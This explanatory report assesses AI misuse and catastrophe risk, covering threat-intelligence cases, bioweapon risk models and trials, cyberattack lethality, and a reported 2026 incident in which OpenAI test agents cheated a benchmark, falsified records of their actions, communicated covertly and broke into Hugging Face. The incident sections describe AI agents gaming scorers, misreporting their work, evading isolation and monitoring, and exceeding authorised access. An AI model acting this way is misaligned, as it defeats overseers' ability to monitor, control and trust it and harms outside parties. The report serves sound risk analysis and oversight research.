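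Outside cybercrime, the people in Anthropic's September report usually already had expertise or government backing. In Yemen, a cell that already had the hardware and knowledge to build a rocket used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software. Claude blocked many of the requests, but the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. Its test of a guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours it returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

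An independent consultant in Mali, working almost alone, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but the system runs on the service's own computers with other AI models, so the ban didn't shut it down. The system would have been useless without the state's ability to tap the networks.

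AI was less useful to people who needed an audience, because it made propaganda easier to write without making it easier to persuade people to read it. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most got little visible response.

The five biology cases come closest to weapons that could kill millions. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic explicitly does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, countries and institutions. In one case, it blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The scientists worked through a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. After Anthropic banned the platform, its operator returned within days and began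 sending biology questions to more permissive models from other companies.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards restricted this person to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or increase its strength. The last two cases involved redesigning toxins and venoms, mostly for stated medical purposes.

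A search of 30 days of activity from institutions linked to adversarial states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Overall, the findings show that Claude was useful to people doing potentially dangerous research, and that banning them was only partly effective. Anthropic doesn't present any of this as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

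### What AI added beyond a search engine

AI helped least in the cases where people died. In Las Vegas, Palm Springs and New Delhi, according to investigators or monitors, people asked chatbots for information that a search engine also provides. A chatbot may find it faster and explain it better, but there is no good evidence that any of these attackers would have failed without one.

In the hacking cases, AI mostly provided labour that a search engine can't, such as trying stolen passwords and sorting the results. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. With AI, one person could handle more victims, and some break-ins took only two or three hours. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to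 Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Anthropic goes further and says lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year ago, as the Associated Press reported in an article carried by WDBO. That is plausible, but Anthropic can't show it from these cases. It defines uplift as the harm people cause with AI beyond what they would have caused without it, but it only observes what they did with AI. AI accounts for 12 of the extortionist's 17 target organisations if the extortionist could have attacked five without it, but only two if the extortionist could have attacked 15. Controlled trials measure uplift better because they include people who work without AI.

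Many of the hackers also still made the important decisions, picking the targets, reviewing the results and working out how to make money. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Kapoor and Narayanan think the difficulty of making a profit holds cybercriminals back, but it didn't hinder the French-speaking activist, who wanted to expose political opponents.

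AI may not help bombers as much as it has helped hackers. An AI agent can carry out nearly every step of a data theft on a computer and try again when it fails. Bartkus and Park had to obtain materials and test them in a garage, and the Yemeni cell had to launch a rocket to find out that it didn't work. More labour from AI would help with some of these steps but not all.

### What the AI companies miss or leave out

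Most of the detailed evidence on hacking comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can rarely check it. The company chooses which cases to publish and says they are its most notable and novel ones, "not typical misuse," so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Microsoft has provided some outside confirmation by describing, in July 2026, a hotel wi-fi attack that also appears in the September report. However, a group linked to the Russian state carried out that attack, not an individual.

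Anthropic also has commercial and political interests in these stories. A report about criminals doing remarkable things with Claude partly advertises Claude and supports the company's case for giving its strongest biology models only to trusted users. But the company also published several failures of its own. In one, Claude refused to help Chinese security officials with surveillance, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target.

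Each company sees only its own service, and often only part of an operation. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence campaign once the campaign goes live. None of these companies can see what people do with open-weight models at home. The police usually learn that someone used a chatbot only after they seize a phone or a company reports a chat. Both the police and the companies are therefore most likely to miss careful people.

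The cases also involve somewhat outdated models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models up to August 2026. The safeguards on those models and the limits on access to Mythos may have worked, or Anthropic may have failed to notice some misuse. In either case, the absence of a catastrophe so far is mostly evidence about models weaker than the best ones now available.

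### Four years without a catastrophe

These cases give some support to the view that AI is a normal technology. Chatbots have been widely available for years, and some people who wanted to kill have asked them for help. If lack of information had been the main obstacle, there should have been more deadly attacks by now, or more sophisticated ones. Instead, the attackers used familiar kinds of weapons, with results similar to those of past attacks. The simplest explanation is that the need for materials and practical skill, and the risk of getting caught, are still serious obstacles.

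Critics can reply that the years before a rare disaster usually look like this. Before September 11, 2001, the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States was the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The attacks that day killed nearly 3,000, so earlier death tolls would have been a poor guide to what was coming.

Four years without a catastrophe are also too few to settle the question. Even if the yearly risk since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had been 11.4%, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would have been 62%. With a yearly risk of 1%, it would have been 96%. Someone who initially considered the two risks equally likely should now lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 39%. If AI became capable enough to help with such an attack only a year ago, that probability falls only to about 47%.

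Researchers would learn more from failed attempts than from years without incidents. If many people had tried to make a biological weapon with AI and had all got stuck on the laboratory work, that would be good evidence that this work is a hard bottleneck. The five biology cases can't provide this evidence, because there is no sign that any of the scientists was trying to make a weapon. There is plenty of evidence that people try to use AI for hacking and often succeed, so the main uncertainty about hacking is how much damage a successful attack could do.

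## Whether one determined person could cause mass deaths with AI help

None of the recorded misuse of AI has come close to causing mass deaths, so past cases are little help in estimating how likely a catastrophic attack is. Researchers instead divide an attack into the steps an attacker would have to complete, and ask which ones AI makes easier. The attacker has to want to kill a great many people, learn how, obtain materials, produce a weapon, deliver it, and avoid detection throughout. Failing at any one of these usually stops the attack.

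### Multiplying the steps

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares biological attackers using a model of this kind, which it calls a risk chain. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who already intends to attack has a 50% chance of avoiding detection and a 10% chance each of getting materials, producing the weapon and delivering it.

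0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

This person has a one in 2,000 chance of succeeding. If AI triples the chance of success at one of the three uncertain steps, the overall chance triples, to about one in 670. If it does so at all three, the overall chance rises 27-fold, to about one in 74. So the dispute about AI and weapons is largely about which steps AI affects.

As Kapoor and Narayanan argued for the Knight First Amendment Institute, materials, equipment and practical skill may remain obstacles even if information doesn't. A step that AI can't make easier limits the danger. If the chance of producing the weapon stays at 10%, the overall chance of success can't exceed 10%, even if AI makes every other step certain. But 10% is 200 times the original figure, so a bottleneck is reassuring only if very few attackers can get through it.

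Multiplying the average chances of completing each step can also make an attack look much less likely than it is, because people who are good at one step are often good at the others. If 10 of 100 would-be attackers can complete all three uncertain steps and the other 90 can't complete any, the average chance at each step is still 10%. Multiplying those averages gives a 0.1% chance of completing all three, but 10% of the group can do so. After allowing for detection, five of the 100 succeed.

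According to *Who Should We Fear More*, a biological attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor than a weak one, even though weak actors are far more numerous. This can change quickly if an attack requires fewer steps. The table below gives the expected number of successes in an invented example where 10,000 weak actors and 10 powerful ones all try, with each weak actor having a 20% chance of completing each step and each powerful one a 90% chance.

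| Steps in the chain | Successes by 10,000 weak actors | Successes by 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

Removing steps greatly helps weak actors but hardly helps strong ones, who would probably have completed those steps anyway. If AI or a commercial service effectively removes two or three steps, the main danger could shift from governments to individuals.

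Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, concludes that only highly resourced actors who set out to do harm could produce a biological agent with very severe consequences. He argues that such an agent would have to be new to its victims' defences, and that it is very hard to predict how a new organism will behave outside the laboratory. He therefore thinks governments should look for the large research programmes needed to make one, rather than try to control access for everyone who works in biology.

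If Montague is right, AI could improve every other step without making a lone attacker capable of such an attack. But his argument depends on the agent being new, so it applies much less to someone who copies a known one. An attack could also fall well short of his worst cases and still kill a very large number of people.

### Skill that written instructions don't convey

The most common argument for a hard bottleneck is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people have historically learned almost by apprenticeship, and says that having the instructions doesn't mean you can carry them out.

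In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, examined past state programmes and found that money and documents were often not enough. The work also depended on people who had practised together for years, and on managers who let them share what they learned. Recruiting a few scientists or obtaining another programme's records did not by itself give a government a working weapon.

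Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a private group that failed for similar reasons. The cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific degrees, including a biologist with graduate training. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed some of its imprisoned members for a 2011 study, *Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, but none is known to have killed anyone. Its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands, but the factory it had built to make far larger amounts of the agent never worked as planned.

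Aum's failures are good evidence that wanting to kill millions and having the money to try are not enough. It is less clear that the cult would have failed with a capable AI model. A secretive group can't easily show its results to an outside expert and ask what went wrong, but it could ask a model that doesn't refuse. Danzig and colleagues took little reassurance from the cult's failures. They compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but a player eventually reaches the loaded one.

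Warnings about amateurs also predate chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, calls the idea that do-it-yourself biology would equip terrorists a "myth". It quotes a prediction from 2003 that home molecular laboratories were "not far off" and one from 2008 about people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. More than twenty years after the first prediction, amateurs have not used do-it-yourself biology to carry out a mass-casualty attack. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions about amateurs, although the people who made the early ones were not considering AI that could analyze a failed experiment and suggest what to change.

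### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on practical skill comes from an experiment by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence of steps.

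Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made them worse, but many people had expected a very different result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast completion rates were 27% with AI and 12% without.

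AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the routine task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller stages, the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

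The interval is wide because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial found no significant difference, but this doesn't mean that AI had no effect.

The details don't fit the theory of tacit knowledge very well either. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be hard for novices, because it relies on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so people can apparently learn from videos some of the skill they used to get from an apprenticeship. The AI group had more trouble where the model had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, because it often got these wrong. Those errors are partly a failure of knowledge,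 which newer models are more likely to fix than poor manual skills.

The trial was easier than a real attack would be in some ways. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to set anything up or buy anything suspicious, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. They also had no reason to hide. The models' safety classifiers were off, so participants faced fewer obstacles than someone with an ordinary account would.

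In other ways, the trial may understate the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and everyone had to stop after eight weeks. Most importantly, the models were from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks, and companies have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

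### Coaching, cloud laboratories and newer models

AI looks much more useful when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. But on one set of long-form virology questions, the group without AI did about as well. On some tests, models alone already scored far above most specialists. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in Hong's trial could use o3, but it didn't help many more of them complete the core sequence.

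One explanation is that an expert can recognise a bad answer and a novice often can't. Consistent with this, novices with AI came to think it was less helpful between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. If this explanation is right, the same model could be much more useful to a trained biologist than to a novice, and the trial would have missed the effect because it recruited only people with little laboratory experience.

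Attackers who lack practical skill may also be able to pay a company to do the laboratory work. In a cloud laboratory, customers order experiments over the internet and machines carry them out. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a collaboration in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. NTI adds that laboratory automation has not yet brought the transformative changes some people expected.

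A cloud laboratory would considerably weaken the argument from tacit knowledge, because the customer doesn't do the lab work by hand. But the company running it has a record of the order and can refuse it. In the risk chain, the attacker becomes more likely to produce the weapon and less likely to avoid detection. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how carefully these companies check their customers, much like the order screening that Kapoor and Narayanan want from DNA suppliers. An attacker who owned similar machines wouldn't face these checks, but would need a lot of money and someone who could maintain them.

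AI developers have become steadily less willing to say that their models are safe in this respect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter biological safeguards to its best model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make known weapons. OpenAI has applied stricter biological safeguards to its leading models since July 2025, as a precaution. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," but judged that the model had still not crossed its separate, higher threshold for novel weapons.

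These precautions don't show that a novice could succeed, because "we can't rule it out" only means that evidence is missing. But the developers can test the models without safeguards and have commercial reasons to call them safe, and the precautions show that they are no longer prepared to do so. Like Anthropic's judgement, an earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that trained people benefit. Biologists with doctorates who planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and the biologists did not have to carry them out.

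No public laboratory trial seems to have repeated Hong's experiment with 2026 models, or tested trained biologists in the same way. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, and says researchers should start piloting ways to measure how much AI helps experts now. It also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. Until someone runs these experiments, the most important claims about current models are based on written tests and developers' judgements.

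### From laboratory results to a yearly risk

OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats." In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to work out what it would mean for the public if such a warning came true. He considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He estimates how many people could make a suitable virus, how many of those would try, how many would be caught, and how often an attack would turn into an epidemic.

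In his scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics make a virus of a certain complexity, and helps attackers with satisfactory operational plans. If nobody adds new protections, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

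In nearly every year the actual number of deaths would be zero, and the averages are extremely uncertain. His 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were slightly lower, going from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had seen his reasoning, so their estimates are not fully independent support for his.

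Righetti's rounded figures also suggest who the attackers would be. For each group, the table multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus and the share he expects to try in a given year. It leaves out the chance of getting caught.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus, without and with AI help | Capable people who try each year, without and with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
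| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.009, 0.018 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.006, 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.002, 0.040 |

The biologists are a tiny part of the population, but without AI help they make up about half of the capable people who try. With AI help, people with bachelor's degrees make up about 70%, and attempts by capable people rise from one every 59 years to about one every five years. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the share of graduates who try would double once an attack becomes easier. In the risk chain, AI would then change the attacker's intent as well as their skill.

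Hong's trial, which Righetti co-authored, is close to a test of Righetti's laboratory condition. The measured effect was a decrease of 1.4 percentage points in the success rate, far from the 10-point increase that worries Righetti. But the 95% interval for the core sequence extends to a success rate 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%, which would be an increase of almost 11 points. So the trial couldn't quite rule out a 10-point increase, even for 2025 models, though its tasks differed from those in Righetti's scenario.

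A much cruder method gives a similar starting point. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses the finding that chemical or biological attacks become about three times rarer each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. An attack that kills a million people would then be about 1,000 times rarer than one that kills a single person. If there is one attack a year, as the paper assumes, the chance of a million deaths is about 0.1% a year. The agreement with Righetti's 0.15% may be a coincidence. The method, which the paper itself calls naive, extends a pattern from small attacks to events that have never happened.

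### Why cyberattacks have rarely killed

AI's effect on hacking is much easier to demonstrate, because the model can do most of the work itself. In 2026 a model completed an entire attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later test it was 6 of 10. Ten attempts per test are too few to be sure the success rate doubled. If the true rate had been 45% both times, an increase at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

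The exact success rate matters less in hacking than in biology because hackers can quickly try again after a failure. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. By contrast, the novices in Hong's trial needed weeks to find out whether they had succeeded.

Taking control of a company's computers doesn't normally kill anyone. To cause mass deaths, an attacker has to reach a physical system, such as a power grid or a water supply, defeat its safety equipment, and keep the damage going for longer than people can cope. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, largely by operating the switches by hand. Most criminals want money, and have no reason to attack in a way that would make a government pursue them.

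Cyberattacks have contributed to deaths on a small scale. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, disrupted thousands of appointments and procedures. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a patient had died and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the contributing factors. Deaths like this are easy to miss, so the true number from cyberattacks is probably higher than the confirmed one, but delaying a blood test is very different from killing thousands of people.

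*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the most developed argument for a catastrophic cyberattack, but it concerns AI agents that governments build as weapons, not a lone attacker. A government that wants to frighten an enemy has a reason to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, which criminals mostly leave alone. It might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government's own ability to respond. Smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons might find such an agent particularly attractive.

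Dubber and Lazar contrast such an agent with an armed drone. They compare a drone escaping human control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas a software agent can copy itself and keep operating. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent like this. They thought specialised AI tools could already handle each part of an attack except the last, and that the main remaining difficulty was combining them. AISI's simulation suggests that models have since overcome some of that difficulty, though on a practice network rather than a real power grid.

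This is a reasonable argument about governments, but it applies to a single determined person only if that person can steal or copy what a government has built. Dubber and Lazar want states to keep these agents away from rogue actors, and they also recommend non-digital backups for essential services. The backups, which are the sort of measure Kapoor and Narayanan favour, would help against ordinary criminals too. They would keep it as hard as it has been so far for a break-in to cause mass deaths.

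### The novice, the expert and the funded group

The objection that "one person can be enough" covers very different people. A lone novice has the hardest task, needing help at nearly every step and often unable to tell when the help is wrong. Hong's trial is direct evidence that mid-2025 models didn't get many novices through even the laboratory part. Novices are still worth worrying about because there are so many of them. A small increase in ability across 200 million people can matter more than a large one across a few thousand, but as of late 2026 nobody has shown that this small increase has happened.

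A lone expert already has the practical skill, so AI would only have to supply the knowledge they lack. A biologist who has never planned a crime, or who knows one branch of the subject but not another, could ask an AI model for help instead of colleagues who might go to the police. The closest precedent is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, sent them and acted alone. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If it is correct, Ivins produced and delivered a biological weapon without AI, but he used a government laboratory's materials and equipment, and the attack fell far short of a catastrophe.

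The objection is strongest for a small, well-funded group with at least one trained scientist. It can buy equipment, divide up the work and keep trying after a failure. Aum Shinrikyo mainly lacked expertise and good judgement about its own results, and a capable model might supply some of both. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerns this kind of group. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, powerful actors also have an advantage over weak ones as long as the chain has many steps.

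The police and the companies that sell laboratory equipment have a much better chance of noticing a group like this in time than a loner, because it spends more, orders more and has members who may talk. There are also far fewer such groups than lone novices, which makes k in the earlier formula small. But slow diffusion would do nothing to stop such a group, because it doesn't need any business to adopt AI. The critics' argument therefore still holds if "one person" is changed to "a few people with money and training."

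## Harm from an AI system inside its developer, before release

An AI developer runs a model on its own computers from the first day of training, long before outsiders can use it. OpenAI had never intended to release the main model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in did little lasting damage, but it is the best evidence so far on whether a system can cause serious harm while still inside its developer.

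### What models do before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without releasing it to the public. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a report on the subject, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Apollo was especially concerned about companies using their best models to do AI research. Such a model has access to the company's code and computing power, and may help train its successors. If it is misaligned, it could pass its faults on to later models or gather resources unnoticed. Outsiders might not even know that the model exists. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 about seven months before the public could use it.

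Models also act during training and testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Each attempt usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to keep the model's actions from affecting anything else. Developers run huge numbers of these attempts, so even very rare misbehaviour is likely to occur before release.

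Internal models often have fewer restrictions than released ones. A test of hacking ability reveals little if the model refuses to hack, so developers may remove its safeguards. OpenAI also leaves out protections its models have in ordinary use, such as standing instructions and programs that review risky actions. Apollo's main scenario was about models doing research work, but OpenAI's agents caused trouble while they were being tested.

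### A test that agents couldn't pass

The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

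Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group. On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. That evening an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. More than 50 agents found this improvised message board within hours. By July 13 about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

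*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked for every task. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer, partly by falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

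OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check. Many agents had already found the right answer days earlier, and further work did not raise their scores.

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tests but useful to the rest of the group. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have made the group's progress alone. A safety test that examined one agent at a time could therefore have missed the danger.

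### The attack and its discovery

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Both explanations involve cheating, but the second helps explain why agents that already had answers took part.

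On July 11 the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during this phase quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in all. Many had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. One hesitated for this reason, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

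The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained complete control of one. They took a limited amount of private data, obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They had also broken into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud service. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

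OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating on July 19 after a security alert. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted responsibility on July 21. It says the agents did not affect customer data or its products.

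There were many warning signs before the alert. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced the breach to a test on May 7. OpenAI's own timeline begins with a note that an agent left for others on May 12, 68 days before the alert. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related system outage in early July didn't understand what those signs meant. Their repair incidentally erased an earlier message board, and OpenAI restarted its tests. Agents built the new board the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

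OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company made this estimate in hindsight. For its review of the incident, it had improved its monitoring of exactly the kinds of behaviour the agents had shown.

OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Staff who receive a severe alert must now normally pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On August 26 the company said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted the run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

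### Other agents, other companies

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it announced that its models had broken into three companies during security tests (show notes to Shapira, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*). Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured, that the break-ins went back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic found the cases only when it went looking for them, so other developers may have had incidents they never noticed.

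One possible excuse for the models is that they mistook real companies for part of a simulation. This explanation is treated with scorn on Shapira's programme. Even if it is true, it is only partly reassuring, because a model that believes the world is a simulation can still damage the real world, and its developer can't rely on it to behave well in situations it recognises as real.

Yudkowsky and colleagues mention another Anthropic case from July, in which agents manipulated people instead of breaking into computers. They link to an AISI incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described separate incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a security testing company. OpenAI also corrected its description of the Hugging Face incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services.

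More OpenAI cases emerged in September. AI as Normal Technology describes agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository, trying to upload malicious code. These cases suggest that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated. But they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because companies rarely say how many runs they searched to find each case.

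### Misalignment, negligence or a good story

Many safety researchers consider these incidents a failure of alignment, and OpenAI's analysis partly supports this view. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and training then rewarded some of this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also became more common, and OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. If so, OpenAI had accidentally taught the agents habits that they carried into the test.

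Many security professionals think the breach looks more like negligence. Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer, argues that an attacker's ability can be judged only against the security of its environment, and that OpenAI had put unusually persistent agents in a poorly isolated environment with weak monitoring. She thinks words such as "rogue" can hide these weaknesses. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance.

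Both accounts can be correct, because poor isolation explains how the agents got out but not why they tried, and bad training doesn't explain why a company missed warning signs for two months. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The disagreement mainly affects what companies should fix first. When Narayanan and Kapoor revised their views, they explained that they favour spending more on control.

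The available figures support them in the short run. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough at OpenAI's scale. If 1% of 20,000 agents would attack shared systems, a hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 200 to two, and a single agent started the message board in July. However, the other agents would also be less willing to join, so the two might not succeed.

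Large groups of misbehaving agents are also easier to catch than a single careful one. If a monitor has only a 1% chance of flagging each agent that misbehaves, it would almost certainly flag at least one of 700 but miss a lone agent 99 times out of 100. Turning on the monitors would probably have stopped the July attack, but monitoring would be less reliable against a more capable agent that worked alone and avoided drawing attention.

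Other critics think people have made the agents sound too human. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, described the message board as a civilisation and compared its leaders to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that nothing in the evidence shows that the agents feel frustration or excitement, or have a sense of time. In an AI-assisted essay for his newsletter, Venkatesh Rao argues that an agent that uses up its remaining budget to help others resembles a person making a sacrifice, but that this doesn't show the agent is loyal or brave.

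The investigators' methods make this problem worse. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. According to Rao, the investigators warned that these agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were studying, which may have led the team to choose anecdotes that exaggerated the coordination. The evidence for the break-in doesn't depend on these judgements, because Hugging Face had its own records.

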